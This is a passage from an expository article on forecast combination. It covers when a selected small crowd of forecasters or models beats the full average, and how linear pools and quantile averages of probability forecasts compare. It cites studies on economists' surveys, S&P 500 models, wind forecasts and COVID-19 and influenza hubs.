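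This agrees with the results of a large tournament in which people forecast world events from 2011 to 2015. The Good Judgment Project, a research team that took part, labelled its top 2 per cent of forecasters each season "superforecasters". *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) compared small crowds of superforecasters with crowds of other forecasters about three times as large. The small crowds were more accurate, both when people stated probabilities in teams and when they traded in a prediction market, where the price of a contract serves as the forecast. Superforecasters who qualified by making money in a market later forecast about as well as those who qualified by stating accurate probabilities.

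But the larger crowds left out the superforecasters. An average of everyone could have beaten both groups if they made different mistakes. The study shows that a small crowd of proven forecasters beats a larger crowd without them, which is a weaker result than beating the average of everyone. The project also had hundreds of questions and thousands of forecasters to choose from. As Atanasov and colleagues point out, a study with fewer questions may identify the best people less reliably.

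### Can anyone beat the average of a professional survey?

Professional economists are a harder test of selection because they have similar training, use similar data and are all fairly good. Much of the evidence comes from the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. Olsson and Loveday (2015), in *A Comparison of Small Crowd Selection Methods*, summarise Genre and co-authors (2013), who compared the simple average with many other ways of combining this survey's forecasts. The simple average could beat many of the alternatives for economic growth and unemployment, but not for inflation. No method was consistently best across variables and horizons.

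Budescu and Chen got similarly split results when they applied contribution weighting to the same survey for 1999 to 2011. Forecasters in the survey give probabilities for ranges of growth and inflation. Budescu and Chen grouped these into seven ranges, so a forecaster who gave every range the same probability would score 57.15.

| Method | Inflation | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, equal weights | 57.86 | 53.39 |
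| Positive contributors, equal weights | 60.31 | 54.43 |
| Positive contributors, weighted | 60.97 | 54.48 |

For inflation, dropping the forecasters with negative contributions reduced the squared error by about 6 per cent. For growth, no method did as well as treating all seven ranges as equally likely, so the crowd's forecasts held little useful information. Skill at forecasting one was also a poor guide to skill at forecasting the other, since 41 per cent of the forecasters had a positive contribution for one and a negative one for the other.

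An average of the six best contributors scored 62.57 for inflation, better than all 36 or so positive contributors did together. With fewer than three people, the score fell below that of the whole crowd. Budescu and Chen found the best group size after seeing the results for every size, so someone choosing a size beforehand would probably have gained less.

Diebold and Shin went further with the same survey's forecasts of growth. When they tuned their two-step LASSO with hindsight, it discarded the vast majority of forecasters and gave the rest nearly equal weights. Their simpler rules, which average a small group, beat both the mean and the median of all the forecasters and did about as well as the forecaster who turned out best. The test slightly favors these rules, because Diebold and Shin designed them after seeing what would have worked on the same survey.

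Olsson and Loveday made the broadest comparison, testing ten selection methods on forecasts of growth, inflation and unemployment from the European survey and its American counterpart. The combinations of survey, variable, period and horizon gave 30 tests, with crowds of 20 to 58 people. The table shows seven of the methods. A ratio below 1 means the selected group had a lower mean squared error than the whole crowd.

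| Method | Average group size | Average ratio | Tests in which it beat the crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best records, all past surveys | 2.8 | 1.01 | 73% |
| Best records, last four surveys | 2.6 | 0.84 | 87% |
| Best records, last survey | 2.8 | 0.84 | 83% |
| Positive contributors, equal weights | 20.3 | 0.89 | 90% |
| Positive contributors, weighted | 20.3 | 0.96 | 87% |
| Top contributors, equal weights | 8.1 | 0.78 | 90% |
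| Removing one person at a time | 10.3 | 0.74 | 90% |

The last four methods used only the previous quarter's survey. The last one, which applies to people the one-at-a-time removal described earlier, did best, perhaps because it reassesses everyone after each removal. The contribution measure, by contrast, compares each person only with the original crowd. Equal weights again did better than unequal ones once the group had been chosen.

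These gains are large for a survey whose simple average is supposed to be hard to beat, and the timing of the test may explain part of them. Olsson and Loveday describe no delay between making a forecast and using its error to choose people, but nobody can score a forecast for the next calendar year three months after it was made. In three of every four quarters, the survey used to choose people and the survey used to test them also concern the same year. Someone whose forecast for 2006 was close to what later happened would probably still be close in the next survey.

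If Olsson and Loveday scored the forecasts this way, the methods had information that no real forecaster would have had. This would help explain how a method could do so well after learning from one survey. With 50 forecasts and a single outcome, there is nearly always some group whose average is almost exactly right by chance. The method that ranked people on all past surveys depended least on the latest one, and its average ratio was 1.01. Alternatively, economists' relative skill may change quickly, which would make old errors misleading.

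A milder version of the problem may affect the other survey results. Budescu and Chen updated their weights every year for forecasts made nine months ahead, and Mannes and colleagues ranked economists on six-month-ahead forecasts from a quarterly survey. The *Wall Street Journal* test avoids the problem because its surveys came every six months and looked six months ahead. In that test, the top six beat the average of all 11 by only 0.02 percentage points.

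### The case for keeping everyone

People can favour averaging everyone equally even if they think some forecasters are better than others. Armstrong, Green and Graefe (2015) argue in *Golden Rule of Forecasting* that a forecast should be conservative, meaning consistent with cumulative knowledge about the present and the past. To achieve this, forecasters should use all the knowledge relevant to the problem. Dropping 45 of 50 forecasters, perhaps because of a few unlucky quarters, discards whatever only those 45 know.

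Atanasov and colleagues associate the writers James Surowiecki and Scott Page with the related view that a crowd's accuracy depends less on its members' skill than on features of the group, such as its size and diversity. For example, a large crowd is more likely to include someone with a rare piece of information.

Averaging everyone is also easier when membership changes. A newcomer's forecast counts from the first survey, and nobody has to decide how to compare an economist who answered 40 surveys with one who answered six. These changes are harder to deal with when selecting a crowd. Olsson and Loveday excluded anyone who had missed four surveys in a row and estimated the other missing forecasts. The contribution measure can't be used for newcomers until they have a record.

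The argument for using the whole crowd is weakest when many members know very little. In the voting model by Goldstein and colleagues, the full crowd does badly even though every voter has some information.

### Skill, records and shared errors

*Getting more wisdom from the crowd* says that the best method depends on what the person combining the forecasts knows about the judges and about how much their information overlaps. We can use the earlier formulas for averaging and for luck in past records to estimate how much each of these matters.

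Suppose 50 people make unbiased forecasts, and we average the five with the lowest past mean squared errors. The table shows how the squared error of this select crowd would compare with that of the whole crowd. The spread of skill is the standard deviation of people's true error variances, as a percentage of the average variance. The calculation is approximate and assumes that skill doesn't change.

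| Spread of skill | Correlation 0.8, 5 past errors | Correlation 0.8, 20 past errors | Correlation 0.4, 5 past errors | Correlation 0.4, 20 past errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +3% | +2% | +25% | +24% |
| 10% | 0% | −4% | +23% | +19% |
| 20% | −12% | −21% | +12% | +2% |
| 30% | −29% | −41% | −3% | −20% |

When people share most of their errors, a crowd of 50 is barely more accurate than five people picked at random. Using only a select crowd then loses little accuracy, and even five past errors can be enough to make selection worthwhile if skill varies by more than about 10 per cent. When errors are less correlated, including the other 45 people cancels a lot of error, so a select crowd has to be much more skilled to make up for leaving them out.

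This fits the results of Mannes and colleagues. The whole crowd's error was 0.79 times the average economist's and 0.63 times the average laboratory participant's. In a large crowd, these ratios correspond to correlations of roughly 0.6 and 0.4 between forecasters' errors. Three economists chosen for their accuracy on one survey could beat their crowd, but laboratory participants chosen for their accuracy on one question could not.

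Professional surveys probably belong in the upper left of the table, because their members are similar and their errors are highly correlated. A select crowd should therefore do slightly better or worse than the average of all members, and studies of different variables and years would easily reach opposite conclusions. The volunteers on the forecasting website and the fantasy football managers differed much more in skill, and selecting among them helped.

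The size of the group should also depend on the correlation. With a skill spread of 20 per cent, 20 past errors and a correlation of 0.4, the average of the top five would do 2 per cent worse than the whole crowd, while the average of the top 15 would do about 7 per cent better. If the correlation were 0.8 instead, the top five would beat the whole crowd by 21 per cent and the top 15 by only about 16 per cent.

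## Does the answer change for probability forecasts?

To decide how many umbrellas to stock, a shop with a sales forecast of 500 also needs to know how likely it is to sell 600. A probability forecast gives a probability for each possible outcome. For an event such as a recession, this is one number, and for a quantity such as sales, it is a distribution.

Adding a point forecast to an average only moves the average up or down, but adding a distribution can also make the combined forecast wider or narrower, which changes how much uncertainty it expresses.

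### Calibration and sharpness

Forecasts are calibrated if their probabilities match how often things happen. Events given a 70 per cent probability should happen 70 per cent of the time, and 90 per cent ranges should contain the outcome 90 per cent of the time. Ranges are too narrow, or overconfident, if they contain it less often than that, and too wide, or underconfident, if they contain it more often.

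A forecast is sharper when its distribution is narrower. A shop that forecast the same long-run range of sales every month could be perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts would be little use. A good forecaster is as sharp as possible while staying calibrated.

The studies below use scores that reward both qualities. The log score is the logarithm of the probability density the forecast gave to the actual outcome, so higher is better. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, extends absolute error to whole distributions, so lower is better. The weighted interval score approximates the CRPS when a forecaster supplies only quantiles, such as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles.

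### Two ways to average distributions

*Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* (Shandross, Howerton and colleagues, 2026) describes the two usual methods for combining probability forecasts. A linear pool averages the members' probabilities for each outcome. Quantile averaging takes the mean of the members' values at each probability level, so the combined 5 per cent quantile is the mean of their 5 per cent quantiles.

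Suppose two managers forecast sales with normal distributions that have the same standard deviation, 5, but different means, 100 and 120.

| Forecast | Mean | Standard deviation | 90% range | Chance of 105 to 115 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First manager | 100 | 5 | 92 to 108 | 16% |
| Second manager | 120 | 5 | 112 to 128 | 16% |
| Linear pool | 110 | 11.2 | 94 to 126 | 16% |
| Quantile average | 110 | 5 | 102 to 118 | 68% |

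The linear pool has two peaks, and its range is twice as wide as either manager's. The quantile average is as narrow as the original forecasts, and it is centred on values that both managers thought unlikely. The variance of a linear pool is:

average variance of the members + variance of their means around the pool's mean

In the example, the linear pool's variance is 25 + 100 = 125. A quantile average leaves out the disagreement between the means, so its variance is never larger than the linear pool's. The linear pool makes more sense if one manager may be right and the other wrong, and the quantile average if both are making noisy estimates of the same distribution.

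### Diversity can correct overconfidence or cause excessive caution

Krüger (2026), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, shows that the identity for squared error in the first section also holds for the CRPS and a family of related scores:

score of the linear pool = average score of the members − disagreement between them

Disagreement therefore makes the pool more accurate, but it also widens the pool's distribution. If the members are calibrated, these two effects make the pool underconfident.

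Suppose the members' means have an average squared error of 10 and a variance of 2 around the pool's mean. The pool's mean then has a squared error of 8. The table compares this error with the variance that each combination implies when the members are normal distributions of equal width.

| Variance of each member | Linear pool | Quantile average | Actual squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (calibrated) | 12 | 10 | 8 |
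| 8 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| 7 | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| 6 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 8 |

If the members are calibrated, both combinations are too wide. The quantile average has the right width when the members understate their squared error by 2, the amount of disagreement between them, and the linear pool has the right width when they understate it by 4, twice the disagreement.

Now suppose a forecaster replaces one member with an equally accurate but more unusual one, which raises the disagreement to 3 and lowers the actual error to 7. If each member has a variance of 4, the linear pool's variance rises to 7, which matches the actual error. If each has a variance of 10, it rises to 13, almost twice the actual error. The replacement doesn't change the quantile average's variance in either case. The best set of members therefore depends on whether the forecaster uses a linear pool or a quantile average.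 Narrow forecasts with different centres can make a good linear pool, but their quantile average will still be too narrow.

An underconfident pool can still beat the individual forecasts in it. In one of Krüger's simulations, the outcome is the sum of three independent parts and some noise, and each of three forecasters knows one part. Each forecaster is calibrated, with a variance and a squared error of 3.5. The mean of their forecasts has a squared error of only 2.83, so the linear pool, with a variance of 4.17, and the quantile average, with a variance of 3.5, are both underconfident. Yet both had a lower (better) CRPS than a single forecaster, at 0.96 for the linear pool and 0.95 for the quantile average against 1.05. A forecaster who knew all three parts would have scored 0.68, so averaging achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement.

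When one forecaster was about 30 per cent more accurate than the others, using that forecaster alone scored better (1.01) than the equal-weight linear pool (1.09). A large enough gap in skill can therefore justify selecting a single forecaster for probability forecasts too.

### When should a pool admit one more member?

Krüger's result also shows when to add a forecast to an equal-weight linear pool. The newcomer must be accurate enough and different enough from the existing members. Some algebra turns this into an exact condition for scores where lower is better:

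s − S < [nδ − (2n + 1)D]/(n + 1)

Here n is the number of existing members, S is their average score, D is the disagreement between them, s is the newcomer's score, and δ is the newcomer's average divergence from the existing members. The divergence between two forecasts is the expected loss in score from using one of them if the other were true.

Suppose four models have an average CRPS of 1.00 and a disagreement of 0.05, so their pool scores 0.95. Adding a fifth model that scores 0.98, better than the average member, worsens the pool's score to 0.953 if the new model's average divergence from the others is 0.07. Adding a model that scores 1.10 instead improves the pool's score to 0.94 if its average divergence from the others is 0.30. A forecaster who ranked the two candidates by their own scores would pick the wrong one, as can also happen with point forecasts.

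In Krüger's forecasts of two measures of American inflation, adding a second forecast to the better one worsened the score. One forecast came from a survey of professionals and the other from a statistical model. For the current quarter, the survey scored 1.10, the model 1.47 and their equal-weight pool 1.19, where lower is better. With one existing member, the condition requires the gap in scores to be less than half the divergence. The gap was 0.37, but the scores imply that half the divergence was 0.19. A year ahead, the model beat the survey with a score of 1.67, and the pool scored 1.70.

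Divergence depends only on the forecasts, so a forecaster can measure it before any outcomes are known, even for a newcomer. But the newcomer's expected score still has to come from a track record or judgement. The condition also doesn't apply to quantile averages or the log score. Krüger considers choosing the members of a pool an important unsolved problem.

### Weak models that deserve weight

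Geweke and Amisano (2011), in *Optimal prediction pools*, let past data set the weights of a linear pool. They choose the weights that maximise its past log score:

sum over past dates of log(w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ)

Here pᵢ is the density that model i gave to the outcome on that date. The weights can't be negative and must add up to one.

The working paper *Optimal Prediction Pools* (Geweke and Amisano, 2009) applies this to daily returns on the S&P 500 share index. Six models each used the latest 1,250 trading days to forecast the next day's return, for 7,324 days between December 1976 and December 2005.

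| Model | Main feature | Log score alone | Weight in best pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| t-GARCH | Changing volatility, extreme days more likely | −9317.50 | 0.417 |
| HMNM | Switches between hidden market states | −9336.60 | 0.264 |
| SV | Volatility has random changes of its own | −9460.93 | 0 |
| EGARCH | Rises and falls affect volatility differently | −9549.41 | 0.319 |
| GARCH | Volatility depends on recent returns | −9574.41 | 0 |
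| Gaussian | One normal distribution | −10570.80 | 0 |
| Best pool | | −9264.83 | |

EGARCH was the fourth-best model and scored 232 points less than t-GARCH, yet it has the second-largest weight. SV ranked higher but has no weight. A pool of the top three models would have included SV and left out EGARCH. Even with the best possible weights, that pool could have scored no more than −9284.30, about 19 points below the best pool.

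Choosing models by their individual rank also fails to find the best pair. The top two models together scored −9284.72, while HMNM and EGARCH scored higher, at −9280.34, though neither is the best single model. The best pool contained three models. Removing t-GARCH lowered its score by 16 points, removing EGARCH by 19, and removing HMNM by 31, even though HMNM had the smallest weight.

Geweke and Amisano give a small example of how this can happen. The table shows the densities that three models assigned to the outcomes on two days.

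| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Half B, half C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.55 |
| Day 2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| Log score | −1.83 | −2.30 | −2.30 | −1.20 |

Model A scores best on its own but gets no weight in the best pool. B and C each have one day when they give the actual outcome a very low probability, which sharply lowers their log scores. Pooling them reduces the damage because each gives a higher probability to the outcome the other missed. EGARCH may have helped for a similar reason. It uses a normal distribution, so it gives very low probabilities to market crashes, and the other two models can raise the pool's probability on those days.

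A model's value also depends on the rest of the pool. SV gets no weight when paired with t-GARCH but 29 per cent when paired with HMNM. Standard model selection misses this because it assumes that one of the models is true.

Estimating the weights does make it easier to choose which models to combine. Geweke and Amisano prove that if no outside model would receive any weight when added to a group individually, none will when they are all added together. A forecaster can therefore test the outside models one at a time instead of trying every subset.

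The best pool used weights chosen with hindsight, but recalculating them each day from past data lowered the score by only 3 points. Equal weights on the three useful models scored −9265.62, less than 1 point below the best pool, so the exact weights hardly mattered once the right models were included. The total gain over t-GARCH was also modest, at about 0.7 per cent more density on a typical day. With one series and six models, this example shows that ranking can fail, but not how often.

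### Pooling wind forecasts

In *Efficient pooling of predictions via kernel embeddings*, Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel (2024) give a fast way to calculate the linear-pool weights that minimise the CRPS and related scores. They tested it on forecasts of wind speed at 82 Swiss weather stations, up to 33 hours ahead. The forecasts came from three weather models, which produced 11, 21 and 51 possible wind speeds respectively. The three researchers estimated the weights on two years of data and tested them on the data that followed.

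The equal-weight pool beat all three models at some horizons but lost to the most detailed model, COSMO-1E, at others. The pool with estimated weights beat every model at every horizon, with a CRPS 10 to 16 per cent lower than COSMO-1E's.

Changing the shape of the distributions helped even more, improving accuracy by another 10 to 18 per cent. The original forecasts were too high and too narrow. Allen and colleagues sorted each model's sample from lowest to highest and gave each position its own weight. Most of the weight went to the lowest and highest values, which shifted the forecasts down and widened them.

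They then repeated the test after correcting each model's bias and spread. Pooling now improved little on COSMO-1E alone, and the central positions got more weight, probably because a linear pool of calibrated forecasts is too wide. COSMO-1E was still the most accurate model, but the coarsest, ECMWF IFS, got the highest weight.

Accuracy was also a poor guide to weight within each model's sample. One run starts from the best estimate of current weather, while the others start from slightly altered conditions. When Allen and colleagues weighted the runs separately, the best-estimate run got the least weight, even though it usually had the lowest squared error.

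### Epidemic forecast hubs

A forecast hub collects predictions from many research teams and combines them every week. Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, used the American COVID-19 hub to test whether the combined forecast should include every team. Teams submitted quantiles for weekly cases and deaths in each state, one to four weeks ahead.

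The untrained combination took the equal-weight median of all the teams' values at each quantile. The trained combinations kept the ten teams with the best scores over the previous 12 weeks and took a weighted mean or median of their quantiles. A parameter re-estimated each week set how strongly the weights favoured the better-scoring teams.

While Ray and colleagues were developing the methods, up to April 2021, training made the combinations more accurate for both cases and deaths. They then fixed the methods and tested them on forecasts made from May 2021 to March 2022. Training still helped for deaths but not for cases, where the average scores of the trained mean and median were worse than the untrained median's by about 2,000 and 2,400 weekly cases, respectively.

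Deaths follow cases, so teams could use recent cases to predict deaths, and some teams did this consistently well. They had no similar early signal for cases. In July 2021 only one team predicted the rapid growth of the Delta wave, and it had the best score by far. It kept predicting growth as the wave began to fade, and within weeks it had the worst score. The trained combinations gave it more weight just as its accuracy fell sharply, and something similar happened with another team in the Omicron wave.

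Capping each team's weight at 20 or 30 per cent would have greatly improved the case forecasts, but a 10 per cent cap, which amounts to weighting the top ten teams equally, would not have helped. Ray and colleagues did this analysis afterwards, so it is weaker evidence than the main test.

In Europe, the trained combinations did worse for both cases and deaths. About half the teams there covered only a few countries, so a pool of the ten best teams could leave some countries with very few forecasts.

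Using the median helped more consistently than training the weights. The equal-weight mean usually scored about the same as the median, but it sometimes failed badly when one team submitted an extreme forecast. The American hub switched from the mean to the median in July 2020. It adopted a trained median for forecasts of deaths in November 2021 and limited each team's weight to 30 per cent from January 2022.

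Influenza forecasts give similarly mixed results. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026) tested six trained combinations on three seasons of US hospital admissions. The weights were based on the previous two, four or six weeks, and no model's weight could exceed 30 per cent. The table gives each combination's weighted interval score divided by that of the untrained median, so a figure below 1 means training helped.

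| Operator and training period | National 2022–23 | National 2023–24 | National 2024–25 | States 2022–23 | States 2023–24 | States 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median, 2 weeks | 1.10 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Median, 4 weeks | 0.97 | 1.11 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| Median, 6 weeks | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.08 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1.01 |
| Mean, 2 weeks | 2.32 | 1.02 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
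| Mean, 4 weeks | 3.53 | 1.05 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| Mean, 6 weeks | 3.59 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 1.04 |

Training helped in 23 of the 36 comparisons, but no method helped in all six columns. The two-week mean more than doubled the national score in 2022–23 but reduced it by 20 per cent in 2024–25. The two-week median came closest to a safe choice, with one loss and an average gain of about 3 per cent, though nobody could have known this in advance.

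The comparison also mixes the effects of weighting and membership, because a trained combination could include only models with a forecast for every week of its training period. In 2022–23 this left just four to nine models for the states.

Frutos and colleagues suggest keeping the untrained median until a trained method proves consistently better. The untrained median remains the official method of FluSight, the influenza hub run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

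The untrained median is somewhat overconfident. Its 95 per cent ranges contained the outcome only 81 to 92 per cent of the time, depending on the season and whether the forecasts were national or state-level. A linear pool would be wider, but Shandross and colleagues report that simple linear pools of short-term epidemic forecasts tend to be too wide. The median can be too narrow and the linear pool too wide if the members are mildly overconfident, like those with a variance of 7 in the earlier table. For longer-term COVID-19 projections, where the models were more overconfident, a trimmed linear pool did best.

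Including every team's forecast in a combination doesn't guarantee a high rank. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) ranks the FluSight combination 8th of 33 entries in 2023–24 and 20th of 43 in 2024–25. In the second season, the combination's 90 per cent ranges contained the outcome only 76 per cent of the time.

Dudley and Eisenberg (2025), in *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, attribute the small gains from combining to shared errors. Among the COVID-19 case forecasts they examined, the average error correlation was about 0.60, and it was 0.82 within three groups of similar models. For deaths, the hub's combination had 0.66 times the error of a simple baseline, compared with 0.67 for the best single model and 0.87 for the median one. The combination therefore had 24 per cent less error than the median model. This is close to the result from the formula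 for correlated errors, by which averaging 28 equally good models with a correlation of 0.60 should reduce the typical error by about 22 per cent.

Dudley and Eisenberg want hubs to publish how much each model improves the combination and to give more weight to models that make different errors. They also suggest combining similar models first, so that many near copies don't dominate the result. They did not test whether a hub run this way would forecast better.

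## Which choices are left to the modeller, and how can they be justified?

Two analysts can apply the same pooling method to the same data and produce different forecasts, because every method leaves some decisions to its user. One analyst might keep the best quarter of the models and the other the best half. If neither can justify the choice, a good result may be partly due to luck, or to an analyst trying both and reporting the better one.

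Kourentzes and colleagues note that Aiolfi and Timmermann found pooling beneficial but recognised that their methods depend on "multiple subjective choices by the modeller". Kourentzes and colleagues also call it arbitrary to keep a fixed share of the top-ranked forecasts. Both points concern choices that the data don't determine, and neither implies that the resulting forecasts are poor.

Critics may call a choice subjective because it depends on who makes it, or arbitrary because it has no reason behind it. A manager who leaves out seasonal models because a product sells evenly all year has made a subjective choice, but not an arbitrary one.

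### Seven choices in one forecast

Li and Ruan (2026), in *Recovery-Informed Forecasting Strategy Enhancement*, give an everyday example. They entered a competition to forecast how many people would travel from mainland China to each of 20 destinations between August 2023 and July 2024. They first estimated how many would have travelled without the pandemic. To do so, they fitted 17 models to data from before 2018, compared the models' forecasts for 2018 and 2019, and kept the "top 80%". The table lists the choices in the order a forecaster faces them.

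| Choice | Li and Ruan's decision | A reasonable alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate set | 17 models, three of them versions of one method | One version of each method |
| Criterion | Forecast error | Forecast error and error correlation |
| Validation period | 2018 and 2019 | 2019 only |
| Cut-off | Top 80 per cent | Top half |
| Combination operator | Mean | Median |
| Weights | Equal, inverse to error, or from a regression | Equal only |
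| Loss used to judge success | Scaled error, with all destinations equal | Scaled error, weighted by number of travellers |

With two options for each choice, there are already 128 procedures, and most forecasters could defend any of them.

Li and Ruan kept 13 of 17 models, or 76 per cent; 80 per cent would have been 13.6. They dropped the four with the highest percentage errors. Ranking by root mean squared error would have kept one of them, a random walk with drift, and removed a more complex seasonal model called TBATS instead. Root mean squared error is measured in travellers, so it depends mostly on the busiest destinations, such as Hong Kong. With percentage error, a 10 per cent miss counts equally for every destination.

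The loss used to judge forecasts can also change the conclusion. Li and Ruan compared three shapes for the recovery in travel. A quadratic curve did best when they averaged the scaled errors over destinations, with an error of 1.99 against 2.81 for a logistic (S-shaped) curve, but the logistic curve did best when they weighted destinations by the number of travellers (1.49 against 2.18). So a small tour operator in Austria and an airline with most of its flights to Hong Kong could reasonably prefer different curves.

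Past research gives only limited help with the other choices. For the operator, Wang and colleagues find little consensus on whether the mean or the median is more accurate. They also cite Elliott and Timmermann (2004), who show that the best weights depend strongly on how unequal the losses from forecasting too high and too low are. A bakery that loses more from an empty shelf than from a stale loaf may therefore need different weights from a bakery for which the reverse is true, even if both have the same forecasts.

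Some choices also depend on each other. *Forecasting large collections of time series* (2023) questions judging accuracy and diversity separately, because an analyst who screens for accuracy first may drop an inaccurate forecast that would have improved the pool.

### Does automation remove the choice?

Kourentzes and colleagues designed forecast islands so that the modeller does not have to pick a cut-off. Wang, Kang and Li point out that the method is otherwise identical to keeping a top quantile. The modeller still chooses the candidate set, the criterion, the validation period and everything done after the pool is formed.

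Changing the criterion can reorder the whole list of models. In the earlier example with 19 exponential smoothing models, the model with the best AIC ranked eleventh by adjusted R². An automatic cut-off can't determine which ranking to use.

The multiplier of 1.5 in the stopping rule is a convention from the statistician John Tukey, who used 3 for extreme outliers. Applying both multipliers to the validation errors that Li and Ruan report for their 17 models gives the following pool sizes.

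| Error measure | Top 80 per cent | Islands, multiplier 1.5 | Islands, multiplier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute percentage error | 13 | 4 | 4 |
| Mean absolute scaled error | 13 | 4 | 11 |
| Root mean squared error | 13 | 12 | 12 |

The automatic rule therefore keeps between 4 and 12 models, depending on settings that someone has to choose. With percentage errors, it keeps only four. Their errors are so close, between 14.7 and 15.5 per cent, that the threshold for a large gap becomes very low, and the step to the fifth model, at 17.7 per cent, exceeds it. Most people looking at the list would cut it after the thirteenth model, where the error jumps from 28 to 41 per cent. The rule can thus stop at a gap that is small compared with later ones, although this doesn't prove that 13 models would forecast better than four.

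Kourentzes and colleagues call their approach ad hoc and say that it lacks a full statistical grounding. They defend it mainly by saying that it works reasonably well. To illustrate this, they took a series of monthly wine sales, formed all 30 top-ranked pools of exponential smoothing models, and measured each pool's error over the last three years. The cut-off from forecast islands, which used only earlier data, was close to the best one, both when models were ranked by AICc and when they were ranked by validation error. This check is useful but covers only one series.

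Automation has another advantage, even if the rule doesn't find the best cut-off. A company with 10,000 products can't have an analyst consider each one, and an analyst who did could adjust the cut-off whenever the result looked wrong. A fixed rule treats every product alike, and anyone can repeat the calculation. Since "keep the top half" has these advantages too, they justify using a fixed rule but don't help the modeller choose which one.

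### Keeping everything is also a choice

The result of a complete average depends on who assembled the candidate set, even though the method has no cut-off and no weights to estimate.

Suppose five models forecast umbrella sales of 480, 495, 500, 505 and 545, so their average is 505. An analyst then adds five near copies of the last model, which differ only in minor settings and also forecast about 545. The average of all ten is about 525, roughly 20 umbrellas higher, although the analyst has added no new information.

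This usually makes the forecast less accurate too. If the original five models each have an error variance of 1 and every pair has an error correlation of 0.5, their mean has an error variance of 0.60. With the copies included, one model has 60 per cent of the weight, and the error variance rises to 0.70.

The median doesn't protect against this, moving from 500 to 545 because six of the ten forecasts now agree. Ranking by accuracy can make the problem worse. If the copied model has a slightly better record than the others, the top half of the list will consist entirely of copies.

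Li and Ruan's candidate set had some of this duplication. Three of the 13 models they kept were versions of the same decomposition method, which separates a series into trend and seasonal parts, so a plain average gave that method 23 per cent of the weight. Duplicates can also change which models a percentage cut-off removes. With only one version of the method, there would have been 15 candidates, and keeping the best 12 would have removed three of the four weak models instead of all four.

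Even a systematic set of candidate models implicitly gives some types of model more weight than others. The 30 exponential smoothing models that Kourentzes and colleagues used cover every combination of five trend options, three seasonal options and two types of error. Four of the five trend options include a trend, so equal weights give models with a trend 80 per cent of the total, even for a product with flat sales, where few forecasters would deliberately choose that figure.

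Combining similar models first, as Dudley and Eisenberg suggest for epidemic forecasts, would bring the umbrella forecast back to 505. The analyst has to decide how similar two forecasts must be to count as copies, but can at least state the threshold and show how changing it affects the combined forecast.

### Putting judgement into numbers

A forecaster can answer the charge of subjectivity by giving reasons for including or excluding a model. If a product is new to a region, its sales there have no seasonal history, but the manager may know that it sells mostly in winter elsewhere. That is a good reason to include a seasonal model, even though the local data can't support one. Knowing that a factory can't make more than 1,000 units a week is also a reason to leave out a model that forecasts endless growth.

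Bayesian statistics lets forecasters use such knowledge without completely overriding the data. The forecaster starts with a prior, a belief expressed in numbers before seeing the evidence, and updates it as evidence arrives. Wang and colleagues describe several ways to do this for combination weights.

Bunn (1975) suggested weighting each model by the probability that it will be the most accurate on any given occasion. Suppose a manager thinks model A is twice as likely as either B or C to be the most accurate, and holds this belief about as firmly as if it came from eight past occasions. The manager records this as four wins for A and two each for B and C. Over the next 12 months, A is the most accurate three times, B six times and C three times. Adding these to the manager's starting counts gives 7, 8 and 5 out of 20, so the weights are 0.35, 0.40 and 0.25. The 12 months alone would have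 given 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25.

Wang and colleagues say the method works well when there is little past data. But counting wins ignores the size of the errors. A model that comes a close second every month never wins, so it would gradually lose nearly all its weight, even if it had the lowest average error.

Clemen and Winkler's 1986 approach uses a prior on the covariance matrix instead. The forecaster states what variances and correlations to expect, and how many past errors that expectation is worth. The method then averages the inverses of the expected matrix and the estimated one, weighted by the amount of evidence behind each:

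combined inverse = (ν × inverse of prior matrix + T × inverse of estimated matrix) / (ν + T)

T is the number of past errors, and ν is the number of past errors the prior is equivalent to. Each forecast's weight is still proportional to the sum of its row.

In the earlier example with two forecasts, estimated error variances of 1 and 1.5 and a correlation of 0.5 gave weights of 0.70 and 0.30. Suppose the forecaster had expected both variances to be 1, with the same correlation, and considered this belief as informative as 18 past errors. The weights would be 0.59 and 0.41 with 18 actual errors, and 0.68 and 0.32 with 180.

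Equal weights are also a prior in this sense. Someone who always uses the plain average behaves as if ν were infinite, so that no evidence could change the weights, while relying entirely on estimated weights sets ν to zero and ignores all prior knowledge. Both extremes need defending, just as a choice of 18 does. Diebold and Pauly (1990) developed a related method that moves between prior weights and regression weights.

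A prior can come from data on many series instead of one person's opinion. *Model combinations through revised base-rates* (Petropoulos, Spiliotis and Panagiotelis, 2023) starts with how often each model performs well across many series, then revises these base rates using evidence from the series being forecast. If a model with a multiplicative trend is rarely the best for any product, a slightly better AIC on one product is weak evidence for using it. The method outperformed standard statistical benchmarks on both simulated and real series.

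Stating a judgement in numbers doesn't make it correct, but it does let other people check it. Li and Ruan needed to judge how far travel to each destination would have recovered by July 2024. They scored each destination from 1 to 5 on travel policy, distance and recovery so far, and published a formula that converts the average score into a recovery coefficient:

coefficient = 0.45 + 0.10 × average score

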